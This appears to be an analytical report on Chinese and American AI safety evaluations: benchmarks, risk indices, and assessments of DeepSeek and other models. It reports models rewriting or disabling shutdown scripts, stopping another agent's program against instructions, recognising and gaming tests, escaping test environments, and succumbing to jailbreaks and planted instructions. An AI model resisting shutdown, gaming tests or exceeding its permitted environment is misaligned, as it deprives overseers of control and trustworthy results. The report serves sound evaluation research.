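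Frontier risk is harder to judge. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, the leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own. If so, they probably do less of the testing that no one requires. Several people who spoke to Asia Society said American chip controls leave labs with too little computing power to test properly. That may be partly true, but reporting the results of tests a company has already run takes almost no computing power.

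A company's silence about safety tests is also some evidence that it ran none or disliked what it found, since publishing reassuring results is an easy way to impress customers. This inference is weaker in China than in the United States, because Chinese buyers may care more about a CAICT certificate, and a company might not want to draw a regulator's attention to a danger that no rule mentions.

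Testers can also leave out results. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* found only hallucination results from CAICT's benchmark in the first half of the institute's November 2025 report. The benchmark once covered power-seeking too, and readers can't tell whether CAICT had stopped testing for it or had stopped publishing the results.

A developer may know a lot about a model before the public does. In December 2026, MiniMax said that its M4 model had broken modern cryptographic schemes with no publicly known weaknesses. The model had also combined several software flaws to escape its test environment and attack the company's own systems, according to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*. MiniMax strengthened its internal defences, restricted some of the model's abilities in the public version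 and offered them separately to selected Chinese research institutions.

The announcement also advertises M4's capabilities, which gave MiniMax a reason to publish that a company with a less impressive model wouldn't have. Still, outsiders need findings like this, and they have this one only because MiniMax volunteered it. Adding it to the SemiAnalysis count would raise the disclosure rate from 3.6% to 3.7%.

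## Repeated safety testing across many models

Outsiders can test models themselves without waiting for developers to publish results. If they give the same questions to dozens of models every few months, they can see whether models are becoming safer. Concordia AI does this for severe risks in both Chinese and foreign models. CAICT, the research institute under MIIT, has regularly tested Chinese models since 2024, but it changes the subject from round to round.

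### What Concordia's monitor measures

Concordia launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025, the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Concordia tested them in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Its summary, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, lists the main benchmarks. Some measure what a model can do, and others measure whether it refuses to do harm or tells the truth.

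| Benchmark | What it measures | Result in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | Top score up from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyberSecEval2 (exploitation test) | Ability to exploit software flaws | Top score up from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| CyBench | Success in hacking contests | Top score up from 25.0 to 40.0 |
| BioLP-Bench | Ability to find faults in laboratory protocols | Four models beat human experts |
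| LAB-Bench (cloning test) | Ability to work through cloning experiments | Two models beat human experts |
| WMDP-Chem | Knowledge relevant to chemical weapons | Scores up slightly |
| SciKnowEval | Refusal of harmful biology questions | 40% of models refused more than 80% |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusal of harmful biology questions | 15% of models refused more than 80% |
| SOSBench-Chem | Refusal of harmful chemistry questions | 30% of models refused more than 80% |
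| StrongReject | Resistance to 31 kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get past a model's restrictions) | 40% of models scored above 80 |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80 |

The two biology refusal tests, SciKnowEval and SOSBench-Bio, gave quite different results. On SOSBench-Bio, 35% of the models refused fewer than a fifth of the harmful questions. Outsiders have good reason to run both tests, because a developer whose model did well on SciKnowEval and badly on SOSBench-Bio could truthfully advertise the first result.

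The evidence on loss of control is weaker. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning sign because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. This is sensible, but a model that lies in a short test may be unable to escape human control, and an agent can take unauthorised actions without lying.

### From scores to a risk index

Concordia gives each model a Capability Score, a Safety Score and a Risk Index for each area. The summary reports the index's percentage increases but not its formula or values, which limits how readers can use the percentages.

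The components matter because an index can give very different models the same score. Suppose, as an invented example, that the index were a model's capability score multiplied by the fraction by which its safety score falls short of 100. A model with a capability of 90 and a safety score of 80 would get 90 × 0.20 = 18, and a much weaker model with a capability of 30 and a safety score of 40 would also get 30 × 0.60 = 18. The first could do great damage if someone got past its good safeguards, while the second has poor safeguards but can't do much. A regulator would want to treat them differently but couldn't tell them apart from the index alone.

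Concordia partly solves this with its Risk Pareto Frontier. A model is on this frontier if no other model is both more capable and less safe. Both invented models would be on it, but a third with a capability score of 80 and a safety score of 85 would not, because the first is more capable and less safe. Most of the real models on the frontier were reasoning models, which had far higher capability scores than other models but roughly the same safety scores.

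The headline figures come from the "cumulative maximum", the highest index that any model has reached so far. Over the year to the first report, it rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. This measure can never fall, and it would rise if one developer released a model more dangerous than any before it, even if 20 others made theirs safer. It is the right measure for someone worried about the worst model an attacker could choose, but a poor guide to the typical model.

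The top published scores on the three cyber benchmarks averaged 49.8 at the start of the year and 73.2 at the end, an increase of 47%, while the risk index rose by only 31%. Better safeguards may explain the difference, but the comparison is rough, and the difference may also come from the weights Concordia gives each test or from top scores that belong to different models.

### Chinese and American models

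In the first round, only OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models consistently scored above 80 against jailbreaks, and both families had consistently low risk indices in all four areas. Google and Elon Musk's xAI did not match those jailbreak scores, and neither did any Chinese developer, so the results did not divide neatly by country. The loss-of-control index rose sharply for xAI's Grok, and the biological risk index rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan, a Chinese model.

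By contrast, the indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax on cyberattacks, biology and chemistry rose early in the year and then fell. A single test would have missed this and, depending on the month, made the three developers look either reckless or fairly careful. The fall is modest evidence that Chinese developers can improve their safeguards quickly, and it happened when no Chinese rule required them to test for these risks.

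Concordia also compared closed models with open models, which most Chinese developers release. The most capable models were mostly closed, but otherwise the two groups had similar capability and safety scores. In biology, however, open models scored notably lower. Concordia doesn't specify in its summary whether they had less knowledge of biology or refused fewer requests, which would have opposite implications for safety.

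These results describe models from 2025, which developers have since replaced with much stronger ones. Concordia has links with Chinese developers through its paid work for DeepSeek and through the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which its staff wrote with employees of Z.ai.

### Two updates in 2026

In its first-quarter report, released on 29 May 2026, Concordia AI said that safeguards against misuse had improved but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

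One likely reason is that misuse is easier to train against. A developer can collect thousands of requests for help with weapons and teach the model to refuse them. Examples of an agent quietly exceeding its instructions are much harder to collect, and the right response is often less obvious than a refusal. Stagnant safety is also more worrying when capability is rising, because the same rate of dishonesty matters more in an agent that can run for days.

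The problem may be worse than the stagnation suggests, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had become much better at recognising tests within a few months.

Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform at WAIC on 19 July. On 12 August it reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold" as multiple models crossed a "key threshold". This was much larger than the rises of 17% to 50% over a whole year in the first round, but it coincided with the new version of the platform used to measure risk.

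The 2025 scores suggest that better models cannot explain the whole jump. Two of the three cyber benchmarks were already close to their ceiling. If a model had scored a perfect 100 on all three, the average of the top scores would have risen from 73.2 to 100, or by 37%. A severalfold rise on the old tests would have required safeguards to collapse, but Concordia had just found that misuse safeguards were improving. The old index may have magnified small differences near the top, but much of the jump, at least for cyberattacks, more likely came from a change of tests or scale.

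The warning could still be correct. Harder tests can reveal a danger that easy ones no longer detect, because a test on which every model scores highly can't show which is most capable. A model that goes from completing most steps of an attack to completing all of them may also score only a few points higher but become far more useful to a criminal. An index that jumps at that threshold would be more informative than one that rises gradually.

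Measuring exactly how much of the increase comes from the models and how much from the method requires testing the same older models under both versions. If a 2025 model also gets several times its old score under version 2.0, the change in method is responsible. If its score barely changes while new models score far higher, the increase comes from the new models. Without that comparison, the "severalfold" increase is good evidence that some models crossed a threshold Concordia considers important, but it doesn't show that AI became several times more dangerous in one summer.

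### Public questions and hosted models

Many of the benchmarks in the first round are public, so their questions can end up in the training data for new models, which can distort the results. A model that has memorised the answers to a test of weapons knowledge looks more dangerous than it is, while one that has learned to refuse the exact questions in a safety test looks safer but may still answer the same requests when they are reworded. Repeated testing makes this worse because each round gives developers another reason to study the test.

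The American testing company Gray Swan avoids this by writing its own questions and keeping them private. By November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. It publishes a separate figure for each benchmark, so readers can distinguish one problem from another. For example, single jailbreak attempts against Google's Gemini 4 Neon succeeded 6.2% of the time for biological weapons and 5.7% for chemical weapons, and the model cheated in 8.0% of runs on ordinary agent tasks. Because the questions are private, outsiders can't judge whether they are any good.

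Private questions also don't stay entirely private if the tester sends them to a developer's servers. Testers often do this because the largest models need more computing power than a small organisation can afford, even when the weights are free to download. Results from a hosted service may also reflect parts of the service other than the model.

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a trial benchmark in Simplified Chinese from an industry consortium, explicitly grades whole systems, which can include filters and other guardrails as well as one or more models. This is the right test for someone who will use the official app, but not for someone who downloads the weights. A developer can also change a hosted model without changing its name, so two rounds of testing under the same name may have tested different versions.

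Ideally, evaluators would test an open-weight model twice, once through the official service and once from the downloaded files. The difference between the two scores would show how much safety is lost when the model runs outside the official service.

### CAICT's rounds with the industry alliance

CAICT runs its AI Safety Benchmark with the AIIA, the industry alliance. The first questions, in 2024, covered power-seeking and a model's "inclination for anti-humanity". In the last quarter of that year, CAICT tested how well seven language models and nine models that also handle images resisted attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material a model reads.

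ChinAI's *Abandoned?* was partly mistaken in saying that the benchmark's scope was shrinking. Ding later acknowledged in ChinAI having missed a detailed set of tests on coding models from July 2025. Two benchmarks had lapsed. SuperCLUE-Safety, from a leading Chinese testing group, had not added models since January 2024, though the group was updating its other benchmarks every week. The results for Flames, from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, dated from December 2023.

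In the July 2025 round, CAICT tested 15 open coding models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek.

| CAICT's rating | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

CAICT tested the models on three kinds of task. The models did worst when testers described a program in words and asked for the code. According to Concordia AI, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. When testers used more advanced prompts to get past the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time. They resisted in 53.7% of cases when asked to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose. They also made errors when explaining code in words, but CAICT considered that task less open to misuse.

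A figure of 9.5% is more serious than it may sound, because an attacker can try again. If each output were independent, someone who asked ten times would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one piece of harmful code that worked without changes. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again, but a determined person can also learn from each refusal.

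CAICT's other results are harder to interpret. It found that one Chinese reasoning model from 2025 had a "200% surge" in harmful output when testers tried to lead it astray. The rate therefore tripled, but it could have risen from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. In a joint test with Ant Group, CAICT found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new type of "content security risk". CAICT also tested 15 models for hallucinations, and according to Ding, all of them made things up more than 10% of the time.

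CAICT leaves model names out of most of its results, though R1 is an exception. Readers know which three companies made the 15 coding models but usually not which model got which score. The two high-risk models could both be DeepSeek's, which entered only two, or they could be two of Alibaba's nine. A bank choosing a coding model can't use the results to avoid the worst one, and that model's developer faces no public pressure to fix it.

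Anonymity is defensible because companies may be more willing to take part if a bad result won't embarrass them, and an early test may be unfair to some models. MLCommons also withheld the names in its Chinese trial, saying the benchmark was still under development. That justification weakens with time, and CAICT had been testing for more than a year by July 2025. It could tell companies their scores privately, give them 90 days to improve, and then publish the names.

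CAICT's 2026 certification tests fall into five categories, and only the first is mainly about the safety of models themselves.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Internal safety of AI | Coding models |
| Platforms | Trustworthiness of the platforms on which companies develop large models |
| Applications | AI smartphones |
| AI used for security | Automated security tests of agents |
| Infrastructure | "AI coding autonomy rate" |

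Because entry is voluntary, the models that get certificates are a biased sample. A company will enter the model it expects to pass and leave out one with known problems. Companies may feel some pressure to take part, since CAICT's leading role in the AIIA probably gives it considerable influence over the industry, as IAPS points out, but that pressure need not extend to entering their riskiest models. CAICT could test open-weight models without waiting for companies to enter them, and testing a mandatory list of the most downloaded ones would be more informative than testing whichever models companies choose.

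Unlike Concordia's rounds, CAICT's also can't show a trend, because they measure different things. One model's resistance to prompt injection in 2024 can't be compared with another's hallucination rate in 2025 or a third's ability to write malware. To show change, CAICT would have to keep some questions the same between rounds. It has the access and staff to do this, and could easily start by repeating the coding tests on the same three companies' newest models.

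### A benchmark from the industry ministry

In July 2026 another institute under MIIT, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began recruiting companies and experts to build a new safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the centre argued existing frameworks could not meet complex governance needs and industry needed a standardised platform for compliance. CAICT, which belongs to the same ministry, already runs a benchmark, so MIIT may end up with two competing tests.

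The plan has six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The centre wants to combine human oversight with stress tests and fuzzing, in which software feeds a system many unusual inputs to see what breaks. The targets include hallucination, data leaks and jailbreaks.

The benchmark is to cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the national standard for generative AI services. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The centre is probably building a shared way to test what companies now test with question banks they write themselves.

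That would be a real improvement on the present system, which lets a company write easy questions and then report a high score. But the standard's list leaves out frontier risks. If the centre keeps to that list, it will measure how well a model resists jailbreaks that ask for forbidden political content or private data, and the developer will still need a separate test to find out whether the same jailbreaks produce instructions for a pathogen.

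CAICT observed in its November 2025 report that Chinese and foreign benchmarks use similar methods, but that foreign ones focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. Concordia's platform is the main Chinese exception, and it has no power over whether a model is released.

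## Safety assessments of individual models

Concordia's monitoring platform tests dozens of models with the same questions. Testers who study one model closely can also turn its safeguards on and off, adjust their attacks as they go and read the logs to see how it reached an answer. In 2026, two Chinese groups, an American research group and the US government published tests of DeepSeek's models.

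### The assessment DeepSeek paid for

In September 2025, Chang and Hsiao wrote in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* that DeepSeek had reportedly evaluated its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. In November 2026, Concordia published an assessment that DeepSeek had commissioned. It covers V4 Pro 0813, the version of DeepSeek's flagship model released on 13 August 2026.

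Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek could not change or block the findings. The two sides agreed the fee in advance, so it did not depend on what Concordia found. These are good terms, but they protect the independence of only one report. A developer can still choose its assessor, and an assessor may hope for another contract. Concordia did publish a result that was bound to bring its client bad publicity, which is some evidence that the terms worked.

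Concordia published the report about 15 weeks after DeepSeek released the model, too late for anyone to withdraw the weights. Tencent had outside firms test its Hy4 model before release, according to Stan. A bad result at that stage can still change the developer's plans.

Concordia ran 36 evaluations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Sixteen measured what the model can do, 13 how it tends to behave, and seven how well it resists attacks. Concordia compared the results with those of the April version of V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

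| Area | What Concordia found about V4 Pro 0813 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Helps people find and exploit software flaws, but can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biological risks | Beats human baselines on some tests and may help with laboratory troubleshooting and with interpreting DNA and protein sequences |
| Chemical risks | Knows a lot of chemistry, but is not the strongest model tested on advanced reasoning or hazardous compounds |
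| Harmful manipulation | Makes covert attempts that are easier to spot than its predecessor's; avoids harmful persuasion more often than before, but clearly less often than the other models |
| Loss of control | Has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long |

V4 Pro had weaker dangerous capabilities than both the best closed model and the best open one in all five areas. Under the risk policy DeepSeek published a week later, these results would probably put the model in the lowest level, which has the lightest conditions for open release.

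The biology result is harder to interpret than the others. V4 Pro beat people at finding faults in a laboratory protocol, but that is only one step in making a biological weapon. Le Monde Informatique notes that the tests don't establish whether the model could help with every stage. However, a person with some training might need help with only one or two stages, so a model could be dangerous without being able to help with all of them.

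### Weak safeguards on a weaker model

Concordia AI warns that lower dangerous capabilities "do not necessarily mean lower deployment risk". V4 Pro's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when Concordia AI's testers used adaptive jailbreaks, changing their approach in response to the model's refusals. External guardrails, such as filters around the model, improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Stan reports that the American research group FAR.AI had also found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle across high-risk areas.

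With guardrails on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. This comparison is useful to a company choosing between hosted services, provided the other models were tested with similar guardrails.

The risk from the downloaded model could be higher than Concordia measured. Concordia's tests were "black-box", meaning the testers sent requests through an API and saw only the responses. Testing without guardrails gives a fair idea of how the model behaves as DeepSeek released it, but not of how it behaves after someone has retrained it to refuse less. Concordia could also test a retrained version, because the weights are public.

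### The shutdown script

The most widely reported result came from a test of whether V4 Pro would let itself be switched off. The testers gave the model tasks in a computer environment that contained a script for shutting it down, and checked whether the model would edit the script, which it was able to do (Faisal, 2026, *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*).

V4 Pro rewrote the script in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. In one case without guardrails, it changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and kept working.

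These percentages are hard to weigh without the number of runs, which Concordia's public summary doesn't give, as Faisal points out. The smallest number that would produce exactly 40% and 12% is 25 runs in each condition. The table shows how much chance alone could affect the results with 25 and 250 runs per condition, using the usual 95% range.

| Runs in each condition | Range around 40% | Range around 12% |
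|---|---|---|
| 25 | 23% to 59% | 4% to 30% |
| 250 | 34% to 46% | 9% to 17% |

With 25 runs, the two ranges overlap and the guardrails' real effect could be quite small, but with 250 runs the guardrails clearly help. In either case, V4 Pro resisted shutdown too often for the behaviour to be a rare glitch.

Concordia's researchers caution against reading the behaviour as intent. It could come from training rather than a wish to survive, since developers train agents to finish tasks and get around obstacles, which can include a script that stops the work. Whatever the reason, a company running such an agent would have a serious problem because its off switch might fail.

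The problem also occurs outside China. *Shutdown Resistance in LLMs*, a 2025 study with more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, found that Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task. The highest sabotage rate was 97%, and results varied widely with the wording and placement of the instructions. We therefore can't use a 40% rate in one test to rank DeepSeek against a developer whose model was given a different test.

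### Fangcun's 39%

A month before Concordia's report, another Beijing group, Fangcun AI, published a very similar figure. The group, whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017, according to *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown.

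| | Concordia | Fangcun |
|---|---|---|
| Model | V4 Pro 0813 | V4.1 Flash-1017 |
| Published | November 2026 | October 2026 |
| Paid by DeepSeek | Yes | No |
| Access | Black-box API | Public API |
| Higher rate | 40%, without guardrails | 39%, after a bare warning of shutdown |
| Lower rate | 12%, with guardrails | 2%, when told to allow shutdown |

The match between 40% and 39% is probably a coincidence, because the groups tested different models and used different set-ups. *Early Testers Hail 'Incredibly Fast' DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Beta Tests* (Liu, 2026) reports that V4.1 Flash has a new architecture. The general finding is more convincing than the numbers, because two groups, only one of them paid by DeepSeek, found that its models often disable an off switch when nobody has told them not to.

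Concordia added protection around the model, while Fangcun changed the instructions, so the gap between 12% and 2% doesn't mean that Flash is safer than Pro. Fangcun's result fits the idea that the model treats shutdown as an obstacle to its work, since a model trying to preserve itself would presumably resist even when told that people may shut it down. The result also suggests a simple precaution, telling every agent that people may stop it at any time.

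Instructions don't always work, however. In a separate long task, V4.1 Flash stopped another agent's program to free up memory, even though the testers had told it not to interfere with that program. AsiaOne quotes the Fangcun researchers as saying that when work stalls, the model's "drive to finish the job can still override caution". An instruction given at the start of a long job may have less effect when the model runs into a problem hours later.

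Fangcun found the model safer than earlier V4 systems in several tests, including some that gave it an incentive to blackmail or access to dangerous tools. Fangcun received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek, but it was one of the firms that tested Hy4 for DeepSeek's competitor Tencent. A safety firm also gains publicity from testing a famous model. These interests don't make the results wrong, but they are a reason to want the prompts and logs as well as the percentages.

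Fangcun tested from 4 to 25 October, but DeepSeek did not release Flash-1017 until 17 October. Tests before the release may have been on the older models that Fangcun used for comparison, or on a preliminary version of Flash that DeepSeek had been trying out with selected users since September.

### When a model recognises the test

Both groups warned that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and they usually detect it by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. According to Faisal, 80% of the unguarded runs in Concordia's shutdown test showed signs of it.

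In 100 runs at these rates, the model would have resisted by rewriting the script in 40 and shown signs of recognising the test in 80. At least 20 runs must have had both, so recognising the test didn't stop the model from resisting in those runs. The 20 runs without such signs are the best guide to real use, but the model could have resisted in anywhere from none to all of them. Concordia could settle this by publishing separate resistance rates for runs with and without signs of recognition.

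It is unclear whether recognizing a test makes a model's results look better or worse. A model that identifies a situation as a likely test may behave better in order to pass, or worse because it treats the situation as a story in which nobody can get hurt. Fangcun's 2% figure has a similar problem, because an explicit instruction to allow shutdown also strongly hints at what the testers are looking for.

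Chow reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognizing safety tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models. In June 2026 Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, published tests of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. Its founders, Clement Neo and Miro Pluckebaum, used a well-known Anthropic test that places a model in a fictional scenario and threatens its goals or continued operation. V4 Pro noted in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on evaluation awareness, compared with nearly 80% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus.

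Neo Research attributed the rise to a general improvement in capabilities, which is plausible, since a more capable model will notice more clues. The models may also recognize the test from their training data, which could easily include articles about Anthropic's famous scenarios. Concordia saw frequent recognition on what appears to be the same Anthropic test, so part of what both groups measured may be memory of the test.

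Constantin reports that the models changed their behaviour as well as recognising that they were being tested. Chow quotes Neo as saying, more cautiously, that a developer's tests "might not reflect the actual behaviour" of a model in use.

Evaluation awareness most undermines tests of how a model behaves when nobody is watching, such as those on shutdown and blackmail. Jailbreak results are less affected, because working instructions for an attack are dangerous even if the model thought it was being tested when it wrote them. Capability tests fall in between. A model could deliberately do badly, and Concordia searched its logs for refusals and other signs of this. It also found that V4 Pro sometimes looked up answers directly or exploited weaknesses in the test environment, which would make the model seem more capable than it is.

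Safety improvements between versions are particularly suspect. Concordia found the August version of V4 Pro much safer than the April one, and Fangcun reported similar progress for Flash. If newer models recognise more tests, some of that improvement may appear only in tests. Testers can reduce this problem by writing unfamiliar scenarios that resemble ordinary work and keeping them private.

### Tests by the American and British governments

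The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests Chinese models. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, an updated R1 and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4.

In security tests, agents running on the updated R1 were on average 12 times more likely than the American models to obey malicious instructions that an outsider had planted in their work. In tests of misuse by users themselves, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

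CAISI's comparison may favor closed models, which benefit from their providers' filters, while an open model may have to run without them. CAISI partly addressed this by including gpt-oss, whose weights are also public. The results are also old. DeepSeek has since replaced all three models, and tests by Concordia and Fangcun suggest that it has improved its safety training.

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek again in April 2026 and found that the first version of V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with American models in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. CAISI based the figure on a suite of benchmarks and plotted the best American and Chinese models over time. The figure measures general capability, not safety, but it is consistent with Concordia's finding that V4 Pro is behind the leading models. The agreement makes the finding more credible because an American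 government office and a Chinese firm paid by DeepSeek have very different interests.

A model can lag on average and still be strong in one field. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, reportedly identified GLM-5.3, the newest model from Z.ai (Zhipu), as the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. A lag of several months in mathematics would not make such a model less dangerous in a cyberattack on a hospital.

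British government testers have also examined Chinese models. They helped estimate that Kimi K3 was about six months behind the leading American models. In August, K3 got around the restrictions in their test environment. This deserves more attention than the lag, because evaluators usually assume that a model will stay inside the test, and one that doesn't can spoil the results and do real damage.

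### Political answers as a security finding

CAISI also found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did. The finding is believable because Chinese rules require public chatbots to give officially acceptable answers on political subjects.

It is harder to say whether a test for misleading narratives belongs in a safety evaluation. One could object that CAISI groups political content with dangerous abilities, copying a practice that people criticise in China's own standard. An American office also chose which narratives counted as misleading. In CAISI's defence, newspapers and schools need to know whether a model distorts the news, and CAISI reported this result separately, so readers who care only about cyberattacks can ignore it.

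### Two reports for Washington

Two American reports from 2026 present Chinese models as a threat to national security. *Red Lines*, published in June, was written by Daniel Remler for the Center for a New American Security, with funding from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. The House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the other after a seven-month investigation that began in April. Both combine new evidence with results from other sources.

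| Claim | Report | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, often in ways that are hard to track | House committees | Partly their own inquiries, including documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor |
| Zhipu's newest model can build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview | House committees | An American AI developer |
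| An attacker used a DeepSeek model against South Korean banks | House committees | Public reports |
| DeepSeek-based agents are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions | *Red Lines* | CAISI's 2025 evaluation |
| The Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models by June 2026 | *Red Lines* | Remler's review of the public record |

The committees contributed most on the adoption of Chinese models. Unlike a think tank, they could request internal records, and they reviewed companies' own evaluations of the models. Evidence from three technology companies can show how companies decide to adopt Chinese models, but not how widely banks, hospitals or government offices use them. The committees also received classified briefings, but outsiders can't judge what those added.

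The committees rely on others to assess the dangers of the models. The American developer that reported on Zhipu's abilities competes with Zhipu and may benefit if Congress restricts free Chinese models. NIST's separate finding makes the report easier to believe, but NIST ranked Zhipu only among open-weight models and did not confirm the comparison with Mythos Preview.

The committees conclude that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. They write that Zhipu's model matched one that its American developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier, but this example doesn't show a large change in the gap. Their stronger point is that a gap of this length is no longer safe. Once American developers have models that are too dangerous to release, an open model with the same abilities will follow within months, and anyone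 can remove its safeguards.

Remler's *Red Lines* makes a similar but more general argument that Chinese models should be judged by what they can do, regardless of what the best American model can do. This is right, but Remler doesn't always follow the advice. The "12 times more likely" figure compares a DeepSeek model with American models, and the summary states it in the present tense although DeepSeek had already replaced that model.

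Remler also writes that China's system of AI rules is "not about safety in the Western sense" but about political control. That fairly describes much of the filing process, but it is less convincing for the whole system, since TC260's voluntary framework has covered weapons misuse and loss of control since 2024.

The most useful proposal in *Red Lines* is that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a Chinese model's release. Remler complains that the existing assessments came out weeks or months late, after the technical work was complete. The timetable is more realistic than it sounds, because DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026 and CAISI evaluated it that same month, apparently in less than a week. Three days are enough for standard capability tests, but not for adaptive attacks or long agent tasks, so CAISI would have to publish a short first report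 and add to it later.

The South Korean case, which the House Committee on Homeland Security describes from public reports, is the closest either report comes to evidence from real use. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions using an open-source Chinese tool for automated security testing, which used a DeepSeek model. Concordia found that V4 Pro can't complete an attack on a live target by itself, but the attacker in this case didn't need it to, because a person chose the targets and the tool organised the work.

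## Counts of Chinese AI safety research

Concordia AI counts research papers to try to measure how much work Chinese scientists are doing to make future AI models safer. Tests of finished models show little about this work. Concordia counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety by Chinese researchers in April 2026, nearly four times the monthly average of early 2024.

### What makes a paper Chinese

Concordia's database includes published papers and preprints, which authors post online before peer review. Concordia keeps only papers that study frontier models and have a substantial Chinese contribution. It sorts them by topic, such as alignment, resistance to attacks, tests for dangerous abilities, and interpretability.

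Concordia uses "Chinese" loosely. Its 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, listed Microsoft Research Asia, part of an American company, among the key Chinese groups. The report also credited ByteDance with safety research by staff in the United States, though it left those staff off its chart of where the groups were based. Concordia's newsletter also covers papers from universities in Hong Kong. This broad scope is sensible for finding people worth talking to, but someone studying the effects of mainland regulation would want a narrower count.

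A country's share of safety papers depends on how joint papers are credited. Suppose the world produced 100 safety papers, 60 with Chinese authors and 60 with American authors, including 20 joint papers. If each country gets full credit for joint papers, China and the United States each have a 60% share, and the shares add up to 120%. If the credit is split evenly, each has 50%. Both methods are legitimate, but shares calculated by different methods can't be compared.

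Concordia counts only papers with a substantial Chinese contribution, so its figures don't show China's share of AI safety research worldwide. If researchers elsewhere also quadrupled their output after early 2024, that share would not have changed.

### From 15 papers a month to 57

The first two figures below come from Concordia's 2024 report. EconoTimes reports the other two from the 2026 edition.

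| Period | Papers per month | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| About April to October 2023 | 6 | Seven-month average |
| About November 2023 to April 2024 | Nearly 15 | Six-month average |
| June 2025 | About 36 | One month |
| April 2026 | 57 | One month |

The count rose by 58% between June 2025 and April 2026, an annual rate of about 74%. It had grown at almost 90% a year between the early-2024 average and June 2025, but the figures are too rough to show that growth is slowing.

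Monthly counts vary a lot by chance. If papers appeared at random around a steady underlying rate, the 95% confidence interval for growth between June 2025 and April 2026 would be about 4% to 140%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because researchers post many papers around conference deadlines, and June and April fall at different points relative to those deadlines. A six-month average smooths out most of this variation, so comparing it with a single month means comparing a fairly stable number with an unstable one.

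June 2025, with 36 papers, was probably not an unusual month, unless Concordia changed its rules or later added many older papers. AI Safety in China reported that the database held over 700 papers from April 2023 to November 2025. The two early averages account for about 130 of them, which leaves roughly 570 for the next 19 months, or 30 a month. The average would also be about 30 if the count had grown steadily from 15 papers a month to 36 in June 2025 and continued at the same pace until November.

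The long rise looks real, but growing interest in safety may not explain all of it. Concordia leaves out research on small models, so a scientist who has moved from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots adds papers to the count without doing more safety research than before.

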